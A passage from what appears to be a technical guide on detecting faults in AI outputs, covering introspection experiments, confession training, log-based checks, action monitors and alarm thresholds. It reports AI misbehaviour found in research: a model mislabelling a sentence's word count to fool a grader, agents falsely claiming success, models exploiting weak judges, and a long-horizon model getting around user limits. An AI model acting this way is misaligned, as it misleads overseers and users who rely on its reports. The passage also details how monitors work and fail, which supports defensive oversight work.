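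The correction doesn't help a reviewer find the 25 wrong answers, because all 100 answers still have the same score and the AUROC is 0.5. Suppose the model had instead given 50 of the answers at 99% confidence, with 48 right, and the other 50 at 81%, with 27 right. It would still be overconfident by 15 points on average, but the AUROC would be 0.78, and a reviewer who checked only the less confident half would find 23 of the 25 errors. For a soft flag, ranking right answers above wrong ones matters more than calibration, which a builder can often correct afterwards.

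Small models tend to be poor at ranking their answers by how likely they are to be right. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they were right. The entropy of the token probabilities from a single run separated right from wrong answers much better, so it is a better first check for models of this size when a builder can see those probabilities. The paper also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that the internal signal for calibration was orthogonal to the one for stated confidence. A model's activations may therefore contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

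Training can help. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to express calibrated uncertainty in words, and the calibration held up moderately well on different data. None of these results shows how well the strongest current models rank their own answers.

### Injecting a known concept

To test a report about an internal state, a researcher has to know what the state was. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by creating the state artificially in Anthropic's Claude models:

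1. Record the model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread", just before the reply, and subtract the average for 100 other words. The difference is a pattern associated with bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, multiply the pattern by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the answer.
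4. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, reports an injection and correctly names the concept, without having mentioned the concept first.
5. Ask the same question without an injection and count the false reports.

The order in step 4 matters because the injection makes the model more likely to write about bread. If the model wrote "bread" and then reported something odd, it might only be reacting to its own text.

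Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and the other Claude models did worse. For Opus 4.1, the best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model, and injection strengths of 2 and 4 worked best out of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Stronger injections could make answers incoherent. Injections at later layers sometimes made the model mention the concept without reporting an injection.

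Two replications in 2026 used large open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B:

| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False reports without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
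| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | At least about 20% | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9%, depending on layer | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7%, depending on layer | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B before post-training | 39.5% to 41.7% | Not given | 42.3% |

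Zero false reports in 30 trials is still compatible with a true false-report rate of nearly 10%. The Qwen and Llama rates also exclude garbled answers, which were common at some settings.

The last two rows suggest that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, has opposing effects on these reports. Before post-training, Gemma reported injections about as often when there were none as when there were some. False reports were also common in OLMo 3.1 32B, from a separate model family, until training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers reduced them to almost zero. But post-training also teaches models to refuse requests, and removing the refusal direction from Gemma's activations raised detection about sixfold. Macar and colleagues suspect that models learn to deny having internal states, and that this suppresses true reports along with false ones.

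All these prompts told the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers with an injection suggested it had recognised the injected concept. This question is closer to what a builder would ask in ordinary use, but a 20% false-positive rate is far too high for a flag on every answer.

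### What a report of a disturbance tracks

Even a correct report may show only that something was unusual. When Qwen3-235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the real concept was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects an anomaly and then makes up its content. A reviewer should therefore not use the model's description of an anomaly to decide where to look.

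Injection can also make a model say yes to absurd questions. At one setting, 29% of Qwen's coherent answers said it felt as though it had hands, and 16% said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Reports about itself were more common at other layers, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain all of its reports. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also reports that models can detect an injection that ended before they began to answer, so they can't be inferring it from their own steered text.

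Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models could distinguish a concept injected into their activations from an odd prompt. They told a model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations unaltered. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injection in this case too. When Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added "textual manipulation" as a possible answer, the models still couldn't tell the two apart. The reports may therefore come from general anomaly detection rather than from monitoring internal states specifically.

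This criticism is more damaging to claims about introspection than to soft flags, which exist to detect anomalies. A report that either tampering or a strange prompt can trigger could be useful if the reviewer doesn't take it as proof of tampering. But legitimate, unfamiliar requests could also trigger it, a weakness it would share with the detectors in the previous section.

The wording of the question can matter as much as the disturbance. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a vision-language model had to distinguish an injected concept from what was in an image. Removing one sentence from the instructions cut correct reports from 34.7% to 10.0%, and asking about the injection first cut them to 0%. None of these prompts produced a false alarm in 62 trials, so monitoring only false alarms would not have revealed the drop in correct reports.

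In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided open-ended answers by asking each model which of ten positions in a text they had altered, with "none" as an option. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average. But Llama 3.1 8B wrongly named a position in 30% of unaltered texts when the positions were labeled with digits in order, and in 87% when the digits were shuffled.

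The layer also mattered in this kind of task. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 which of nine sentences they had altered. The model was right 89.6% of the time when they altered layer 0 and 37.7% of the time when they altered layer 6 at the same relative strength. A probe could recover some information about the location even from a network with random weights, so success at this task doesn't imply that a model could explain its reasoning or recognise an error in it.

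### Information that does not reach the report

A model may fail to report a disturbance even though its activations contain clear evidence of it. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters while they answered ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. Their reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, which is chance level. In two of the models, a probe on the same activations detected the change with 75.0% and 95.8% accuracy.

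One of the eight, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but it stated lower confidence in that answer when Ferrara had altered its activations. Its confidence distinguished altered from unaltered activations with an AUROC of 0.647. A builder should store the stated confidence as well as the answer, because the confidence can change when the answer doesn't.

Model size doesn't fully explain this null result, because Zou and colleagues got positive results from models in the same size range. However, they had tuned the layer and strength for each model and kept the concepts it located best. A builder can't choose the disturbance this way, so Ferrara's result is probably the better guide to what a small model will report without special training. A model trained to report such changes did better, correctly classifying all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials, using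 directions it had not seen in training.

Zou and colleagues found one place where the information can get lost. A small group of attention heads affects whether the model reports any position, and heads in a later layer help select which one. When the researchers reset the first group to its undisturbed values, the model tended to answer "none", even if the later heads still carried the location.

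### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to report violations of its instructions in a separate output called a confession. The model first answers the user. Then, in response to a system message, it lists the explicit and implicit instructions that applied, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes anything uncertain. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. That score does not affect the reward for the answer, so admitting a fault does not reduce the model's reward.

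In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after an 11-word sentence, apparently to satisfy a grader that wouldn't count the words. In its confession, it marked the instruction as violated.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on datasets designed to provoke hallucinations, broken instructions, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) and scheming. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, not of violations. The model would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations if it broke instructions in half the cases, and 22% if it did so in a fifth. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not recognised. The model also sometimes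 confessed to violations when it had complied.

The training doesn't require anyone to know whether the answer broke a rule. OpenAI assumes that a truthful account with evidence is easier to produce than a false one the judge will accept. To test this, it trained a model using a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, eventually reporting nearly all its violations. This is encouraging, but OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

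In the later paper *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small model that already admitted some failures on arithmetic puzzles and trained it further, rewarding it only for solving the puzzles and not for admitting failure. Across 20 repetitions of this training, the model solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of its failures that it admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. It falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of its failures. In another test, changing only how calculations were rounded during training moved the admission rate between 19% and 85%. A builder therefore can't infer how reliable a model's admissions are from its skill at the task.

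### Faults that go unreported

Like a probe, a model's report can't reveal a fault that the model doesn't represent. A model that has only ever learned a wrong date may state it with high confidence and honestly report no error, however often the builder asks.

The same internal state can also distort both an answer and the model's report on it. Lindsey put an unrelated word into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for that word into the activations before the reply, Claude was more likely to accept the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for saying it.

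A model may also represent a fault but not report it, perhaps because training rewarded answers that hid such faults. Confession training is meant to remove that incentive, but its judge can only reward confessions it rates as convincing. A model's failure to report an error doesn't show whether it recognised the error, and Feng and colleagues could not determine this for their models.

A report can still be useful evidence if the builder measures its error rates on known cases. Suppose the builder has 200 answers with a confirmed violation and 200 without, and the model reports a violation in 120 of the first group and 10 of the second. The true-positive rate is 60% and the false-positive rate is 5%, so a reported violation multiplies the odds of a real one by 0.60/0.05 = 12, which is a good reason to review the answer. A report of no violation multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.95, or about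 0.42, which is only mild reassurance.

These rates hold only for faults like those in the test. Known cases are faults that someone has already found, and a model trained to hide what its graders miss might admit the easy ones and conceal the rest. The test set should therefore include violations that passed the original grading and were found later, for example through logs. Until the builder has such cases, an admission can raise a flag, but a clean report shouldn't cancel a flag from another signal.

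## Recording metadata and tracing a flag to its cause

Logs can reveal a fault that the model doesn't report, but only if the software around the model recorded the relevant facts at the time. A reviewer usually can't reconstruct a missing model version or tool result a week later. Logs also help a reviewer work out whether the input, the logging, the servers or the model caused a flag from any other signal.

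### Fields worth recording

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Model version and prompt version | Did the flag follow a change to the model or its standing instructions? |
| Serving configuration, such as temperature, software version and hardware | Did this answer come from a different set-up than similar answers? |
| Token probabilities | How close did the model come to writing something else? |
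| Stop reason | Did the model finish, reach the length limit or pause to call a tool? |
| Retrieved sources, with versions and dates | What could the answer have drawn on, and was it current? |
| Tool calls, with arguments, results and errors | Did the action happen, and what did the tool return? |
| Task identity and run identity | Which cases are comparable, and which entries belong together? |
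| Detector version, score and threshold | Would the same output have triggered a flag last month? |

The last row should also cover unflagged outputs, since a reviewer needs them for comparison. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives another reason to keep a full record of alerts. Someone could use an automatic monitor to find failing runs and quietly drop them, and a permanent record would make that visible.

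The record of a tool call should show more than whether the call succeeded. *Epistemic Guard* (2026), a design for supervising agents, separates calls that the system rejected before they ran from calls that ran and failed. A rejected call did nothing, but a failed one may have done part of its work, such as charging a card before the connection dropped.

The software that runs the tool should write the log entry, because a model could invent an entry just as it could invent an answer. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), this software issues a signed receipt for every call. The receipt records the tool's name, the number of results, key facts from the output, the time and the duration. It also includes hashes of the input and output, which are short fingerprints that change if the content changes. The model never sees the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt.

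### Three kinds of metadata check

The simplest check applies a rule to one field. It might flag an answer that should rest on a document but has an empty source field, or one whose stop reason is the length limit, since that answer is probably cut off. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a stricter rule for a single tool call, which must name an existing tool and supply arguments that the tool accepts. These rules need no training data, but a call can pass them and still be the wrong one.

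A cross-field rule compares two or more parts of the record. Basu's system checks whether an answer refers to a call that never ran, misstates the number of results, wrongly states that a search found nothing, or cites a web page the agent never fetched. In a test with 1,200 faulty responses and 600 clean ones, it caught 94.2% of the invented tool calls, 87.6% of the wrong counts and 91.3% of the false claims that a search found nothing. Basu created the faults by editing correct responses, for example by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails". Real errors may be harder to match to a field.

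Basu also asks the model to label each claim with the receipt that supports it. Between 85% and 92% of responses included the labels, depending on the model, and the system treats the rest as unsupported. Anyone who copies this design can therefore expect some flags caused only by a missing label.

The third kind of check looks for a statistical change over time. Suppose 1% of a service's answers normally stop at the length limit. On a day with 1,000 answers, the builder should expect about 10 to stop there, with a standard deviation of about 3. If 40 do, chance is a very unlikely explanation. But those 40 answers aren't necessarily wrong, because customers may have started asking for long reports. Recording which task each answer was for lets the builder compare reports with earlier reports.

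This check can miss gradual changes if the reference moves with them. If the share of cut-off answers grows by a tenth every week, it nearly doubles in seven weeks, but each week looks much like the one before. The builder should also compare each week with a fixed period in the past.

### A cross-field rule at work

The rule below flags any citation that the log doesn't support:

```
for each citation c in the answer:
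    fetches = log entries where
        run = the answer's run
        and action = "fetch"
        and document = c.document
        and time < the answer's time
    if fetches is empty:
        flag c: "no retrieval in this run"
    else if no fetch succeeded:
        flag c: "retrieval failed"
    else if no successful fetch has c.version:
        flag c: "different version retrieved"
```

Suppose a customer-service assistant leaves this log:

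| Time | Run | Action | Document | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:01 | 70 | fetch | Warranty terms | January 2026 | Succeeded |
| 10:04 | 71 | fetch | Refund policy | March 2026 | Succeeded |
| 10:05 | 71 | fetch | Price list | Unknown | Timed out |
| 10:06 | 71 | fetch | Delivery terms | 2025 | Succeeded |

At 10:07, the assistant finishes run 71 with an answer that cites four documents. The rule gives these results:

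| Citation in the answer | Result |
|---|---|
| Refund policy, March 2026 | No flag |
| Price list, June 2026 | Retrieval failed |
| Delivery terms, 2026 | Different version retrieved |
| Warranty terms, January 2026 | No retrieval in this run |

The warranty citation may be harmless. If runs 70 and 71 belong to the same conversation, the warranty text may still have been in the model's prompt. The refund citation passes, but the answer could still misstate the policy, since the rule doesn't check the document's text.

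Without the condition on the run, the warranty citation would have passed too. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examine this kind of mismatch, where a citation and a log are each valid but belong to different claims, runs or source versions. Their checker ties each claim to the exact passage, the steps that produced it and the version of the source. When they removed its test for one property, the checker caught only 1.6% to 6.3% of the attacks aimed at that property.

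### Agents that claim success against the record

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often agents claim to have finished a task when the record shows that they failed. The larger of its two datasets has 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, with models from eight families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The final state of a database determines whether a run succeeded. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 (36%) ended with a claim of success, which is about 6% of all runs. The share of failed runs that ended this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

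Advani identified these claims by searching the closing message for phrases such as "successfully" and "has been processed". Human reviewers agreed with the labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200. But the search doesn't check which action the message refers to. An agent that correctly issued a refund but forgot a second request could count as falsely claiming success, even if its statement about the refund was true.

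The second dataset, AppWorld, avoids this problem because the agents write "success" or "fail" in a status field. In 75.8% of the failed runs with a status, the agent had written "success". This figure covers only two agent designs and older models such as GPT-4o, and it leaves out runs that ended without a status. It is also a share of failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often a "success" status was false.

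Advani then trained a small classifier on the words in the tau2-bench runs. The table shows how well it found false claims of success when it flagged the highest-scoring runs:

| Share of runs flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

Advani reports that the classifier recovers four to eight times as many false successes as the best language-model judge at the same flag rate. That comparison is unfair to the judge. The published figures imply that about 45% of the judge's test cases were false successes, compared with about 7% of the classifier's. A judge that flags 10% of those cases can catch at most about 22% of the false successes. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, was 0.83 for the classifier on new tasks and 0.64 for the best judge, so the classifier was still clearly better.

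The classifier depended heavily on the vocabulary of its subject. When Advani trained one version on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.69. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new subject, it recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83.

In AppWorld, false claims of success often followed a series of read-only calls. Advani told the judges that such a series can't complete a task that requires a change, but GPT-4o still reached an AUROC of only 0.54. Once someone has marked which tasks require a change, a builder can instead use code to flag any claim of success on those tasks when the log contains no successful write. A similar check could work for agents that act in simulated physical spaces. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tested ten models, 65% to 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress.

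Requiring a model to check its work before making a claim about it can prevent some of these faults. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) asked four models to design mechanical parts by writing code. When the models had a single attempt and no measurements, 22 of 156 runs produced a valid shape that the model reported as finished but that broke the specification. The count fell to 14 when the software also returned measurements of the part, and to 5 when the software rejected "done" until the model had seen measurements of its final version. The software did not report whether the part met the specification, so the model still had to compare the measurements with it.

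### Anomaly detection in logs

When nobody can write a rule for a fault, a detector can learn what normal logs look like. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, collected logs from two systems of cooperating agents, a stock-market assistant and a research assistant. They reduced each run to 16 features describing token counts, response times, the sequence of calls, prompts and model versions. They trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on labelled normal and anomalous runs. They also trained support vector data description (SVDD) on normal runs only, to learn a boundary around them.

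Peng, Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion*, worked with ordinary computer logs from four supercomputers. Their system, EnrichLog, gives a language model similar past entries, with labels and explanations, before it judges a new entry. The table shows results for Mistral-7B alone and with the two-step version of EnrichLog, which looks up past entries only when the model's first impression isn't confidently normal:

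| Logs | Share anomalous | Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-market assistant | 62% | XGBoost | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Stock-market assistant | 62% | SVDD | 97.9% | 96.3% |
| Research assistant | 64% | XGBoost | 93.4% | 98.8% |
| Research assistant | 64% | SVDD | 87.5% | 97.7% |
| BGL supercomputer | 8% | Mistral-7B alone | 24.3% | 99.4% |
| BGL supercomputer | 8% | With EnrichLog | 99.4% | 99.4% |
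| Thunderbird supercomputer | 1.4% | Mistral-7B alone | 3.9% | 100% |
| Thunderbird supercomputer | 1.4% | With EnrichLog | 93.3% | 100% |
| Spirit supercomputer | 67% | Mistral-7B alone | 82.9% | 100% |
| Spirit supercomputer | 67% | With EnrichLog | 99.9% | 100% |
| Liberty supercomputer | 37% | Mistral-7B alone | 48.8% | 100% |
| Liberty supercomputer | 37% | With EnrichLog | 99.6% | 100% |

The agent results look better than they are. Pathak and colleagues labelled a run anomalous if it took an unexpected path, contained an error or called any agent or tool more than once. Their features include the number of steps and tool calls, so a detector can partly reproduce the label by counting. The definition also includes sensible retries after a timeout and excludes answers that leave out requested information. The runs that XGBoost missed on the stock-market data were mostly short ones that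 took a wrong path without repeats or errors, and SVDD missed all of them too.

Most of the agent runs were also anomalous, which keeps precision high. On the stock-market data, the SVDD figures imply 9 false alarms among 271 normal runs. If only 1% of runs were anomalous and the error rates stayed the same, about 23% of SVDD's flags would be correct.

EnrichLog's results show how much labelled history can help, since Mistral-7B alone flagged many normal entries. Many log detectors first reduce each entry to a template, such as a fixed message with blanks for the numbers. On BGL, some templates covered both normal and faulty entries, so a detector that used only the template couldn't tell them apart. EnrichLog reads the full entry, but it drew on 20,000 labelled past entries from each machine. The tests used 2,000 entries per machine, and only about 28 of Thunderbird's were faulty. With Llama-3.1-8B,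 a model of similar size to Mistral-7B, precision on Thunderbird was only 23.9%. These tests don't show how EnrichLog would handle a new kind of fault or the logs of an AI agent.

### Monitoring whole sequences of actions

In a long task, every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to a result the user would not approve of. *OpenAI's Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model that can work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the sequence of actions as it grows. The monitor checks for signs that the model is getting around a user's limit or a safety boundary. It is stronger than a soft flag because it can pause the session as well as alert the user, who can inspect the actions and let the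 work continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier cases. It says the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were low in severity. It gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, so a builder can copy the design but can't tell how well it would work elsewhere.

### Wrong readings and changed processes

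A strange value in a log can mean that something unusual happened or that the log recorded an ordinary event wrongly. In *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026) distinguish these cases by giving every quantity a true value and a recorded value. A measurement anomaly replaces only the recorded value, so everything that depends on the true value stays normal, whereas a mechanistic anomaly replaces the true value and its effects can spread to everything downstream. "Mechanistic" here refers to whatever process produced the data, which need not be a neural network.

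In run 71, for example, the log records a timeout on the request for the price list, yet the answer quotes a price. Suppose the prompt is normally about 4,000 tokens long with the price list and 1,500 without it. If the recorded length is about 4,000, the list probably arrived and the log entry is wrong. If it is about 1,500, the list probably never arrived and the price came from somewhere else, perhaps made up by the model. Prompt length, which is recorded later, can distinguish the two cases because it depends on whether the list actually arrived, regardless of the log entry.

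Suhr and colleagues tried their method on 5,000 New York taxi trips. One record gave a distance of 9.4 miles for a trip that lasted 12 seconds and ended almost where it began, which implies more than three times the speed of sound. The fare was only $2.50. A wrong distance alone explains all of this. In another record, a trip of 1.8 miles cost $52. The total was consistent with that fare, and the record showed that the flat rate for John F. Kennedy airport applied. The method correctly classed this trip as mechanistic because a different rule had set the price, but the record contained no error.

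The distinction fails when the log records nothing downstream of a value. If the last entry is a garbled final answer, the log alone can't show whether the model wrote it that way or the logger damaged it. Recording something later, such as what the user's screen displayed, may settle the question. The distinction also blurs when the system acts on its own records, because a logging error can then cause a real one. For example, an agent might read a false "timed out" entry and order the same goods again.

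Suhr and colleagues' program needs a diagram showing which quantities affect which, and they tested it only on tables of data. A reviewer can use the same reasoning without the program by asking which later fields would also have changed if the strange value were real.

### From a flag to its cause

Suppose a reviewer has a flagged answer and its log. The diagnosis can proceed in five steps:

1. **Check the record.** Make sure that the entries belong to the same run, that none are missing and that the later fields agree with the suspicious one. Check the detector or rule as well. When Rodrigues and colleagues tightened their own checker, 18 of 519 verdicts changed from pass to fail, and a human expert disagreed with some of its other verdicts.
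2. **Repeat the run.** Use the same model version, prompt and settings, with the saved tool results, and work on a copy of any system that the agent can change. Repeat it several times, since a fault that occurs in 20% of runs has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of not appearing in five repeats. OpenAI notes that its replays didn't always reproduce the original behaviour, partly because it couldn't rebuild the environment perfectly.
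3. **Change one factor.** Run the same input with the previous model version, on another server or with a corrected document. If the reviewer changes the model and the server together and the fault disappears, either could have been responsible.
4. **Compare with unflagged neighbours.** Look at similar tasks from the same day, and at answers from the same server or model version. If the unflagged answers contain the same fault, the detector may have missed a wider problem. If they share the suspicious feature and are sound, that feature probably isn't the cause.
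5. **Classify the cause.** Use the evidence from the earlier steps, and leave the case unresolved if it fits more than one explanation.

| Cause | Typical evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New but normal input | The record is consistent, the answer is right, and other requests of the new kind also score high | Keep the case as a checked example of normal behaviour |
| Faulty data or logging | A corrected source removes the fault, or later fields contradict the suspicious entry | Repair the source or the logger |
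| Serving fault | The fault appears on one server or with one setting, across unrelated tasks | Restore the earlier set-up and check other answers it affected |
| Changed model behaviour | The fault appears with one model or prompt version on every server | Test that version on more cases |

Small numerical differences between servers can also change an answer without any fault, which the section on upkeep covers.

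When a run is long, the reviewer may also want to know which step caused the failure. Naagarajan and Streif used replay to locate such steps in simulated customer-service tasks where they knew the correct actions. They looked for the agent's earliest change to the database after which those actions could no longer produce the right result. Of 596 failures, 66 (11%) had such a step. In most of the others, the agent had stopped before finishing.

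### The limits of logs

Logs contain only what they were set up to record. If the logger crashes for a minute, a test run during that minute will look as if it never happened, and the assistant's truthful report of the test will trigger a flag. Numbering the entries makes gaps visible. The logger should also write "none" when a search returns no documents, so that a blank field means only that the information is missing.

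A detector trained on logs may learn how people assigned the labels instead of what went wrong. When replay found no decisive step, Naagarajan and Streif labelled the point where the agent gave up as the decisive one. As a result, a rule that always named the last step matched the labels 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of runs. On failures where replay could confirm a decisive step, the rule was close to chance. Builders should compare any such detector with rules this simple.

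A detector can also depend on an accidental feature of the test, as the earlier detectors for quirky models did with names. One of Naagarajan and Streif's detectors measured how far a run's text was from the text of successful runs. Its AUROC was 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when a different model did, although the agent's task was the same. A builder who tests a detector with simulated users should therefore try more than one simulator before relying on the detector.

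Detailed logs also create a privacy risk, because prompts, documents and tool results can contain medical details, passwords or other people's messages. Naagarajan and Streif used only public benchmark data, and note that monitoring real logs would require data-protection measures, including users' rights to see and delete their data. Storing a hash instead of the content reduces the risk and still lets a reviewer check whether a saved document matches the original. But a hash doesn't show the reviewer what went wrong, and someone may be able to recover short contents, such as a phone number, by hashing every possibility. Basu's receipts also keep some readable facts, such as the sender of an email, which makes them more useful for checking claims but means they can contain personal data. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full content briefly, restrict who can read it, and then retain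 only the fields that later comparisons need.

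## Setting the alarm threshold and reviewing what is flagged

Each signal described so far produces a score, and someone has to decide how high that score must be before a reviewer looks at the case. The right threshold depends on how common faults are, what counts as one alarm, how many known normal cases the builder has, and how much time the reviewers have.

### Base rates

Suppose a service produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty. The detector catches 64% of the faulty outputs and flags 5% of the normal ones:

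| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 64 | 36 | 100 |
| Normal | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 559 | 9,441 | 10,000 |

Only 64 of the 559 flags are right, or about 11%. In general,

share of flags that are right = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F),

where π is the base rate, T the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate. If 20% of the outputs were faulty, the same detector's flags would be right 76% of the time. This is why a test set with many faults in it can make a detector look far more useful than it will be in practice.

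The flags in the example still help, because 559 outputs picked at random would contain only about six faults. But a reviewer who spends five minutes on each flag will need about 47 hours to find the 64 faulty outputs. Even with a detector that caught all 100 faults but still flagged 5% of normal outputs, only 17% of flags would be correct. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.65% for half the flags to be correct at the original detection rate.

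### What counts as one alarm

A detector may run many times during one task, for example after every tool call. If each check has an independent probability p of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm in a normal task with n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the results for p = 5%:

| Checks per task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
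| Normal tasks with a false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

A builder who measured a 5% false-positive rate on single checks could therefore find that 40.1% of normal ten-step tasks go to the review queue.

Checks within a task are rarely independent. If each of ten checks has a 5% false alarm rate, the rate per task can range from 5%, when all ten respond to the same odd feature of the prompt and their false alarms coincide, to 50%, when their false alarms never coincide. The builder can't work out where in this range the rate per task will fall from the rate per check alone.

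The builder first chooses the alarm unit, usually whatever a reviewer opens and judges as one case. The builder then takes the highest score within each unit and sets the threshold on those maxima, which works whether or not the checks are independent. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) does this for single outputs. Its monitor raises an alarm the first time any step of an answer looks unsafe enough, and at most one alarm is counted per answer. For an agent, the unit may need to be larger, because one task can include several answers and repeated attempts.

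### How many normal cases a threshold needs

If a threshold is set so that 5% of a sample of known normal cases score above it, its true false-positive rate is about as likely to be above 5% as below, because the sample only gives an estimate of how all normal cases would score. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, set thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated datasets, and about half of the thresholds had a true false-positive rate above 5%.

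A safer method sets the threshold at the highest score among m normal units and flags only what scores above it. To see how large m must be, let α be the highest acceptable false-positive rate and c the score that exactly a share α of all normal units exceed. The threshold is too low only if it falls below c, which requires all m scores to fall below c. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so the probability that all of them do is (1 − α)ᵐ. If the builder accepts a probability δ of ending up with too low a threshold, then

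(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ, and so m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

The inequality changes direction because log(1 − α) is negative. For a 5% limit with 95% confidence, both α and δ are 0.05 and the right-hand side is 58.4, so the builder needs 59 independent normal units. Stricter limits need many more:

| Highest acceptable false-positive rate | Normal units needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
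| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The 0.65% rate in the base-rate example would take about 460.

With only 59 units, the threshold is usually stricter than necessary. The true false-positive rate averages 1/60, or about 1.7%, so the detector misses some faults it would catch at a 5% rate. More normal units let the builder use a lower threshold at the same confidence. In Gao's tests, a 5% limit allowed a threshold at the second-highest score with 100 units and at the twelfth-highest with 372.

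A builder can use fewer calibration units by accepting a weaker guarantee. Schirmer and colleagues compare the 95% guarantee with one that holds only on average over many possible calibration samples. By their formula, 19 normal units are enough for an average false-alarm rate of 5%, but the rate at the builder's own threshold may well be higher. They recommend the 95% guarantee when a single violation would have serious consequences and there are enough calibration units.

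Neither guarantee limits how many faults are missed. A threshold based on 59 normal units can satisfy the 5% limit and still catch no faults. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) likewise notes that controlling false positives does not by itself limit the share of unsafe cases missed. The units must also be independent, so 59 answers from one long conversation don't count as 59 units. They must come from the same mix of tasks, users and model versions that the detector will be used on. The section on upkeep covers what happens after a model update.

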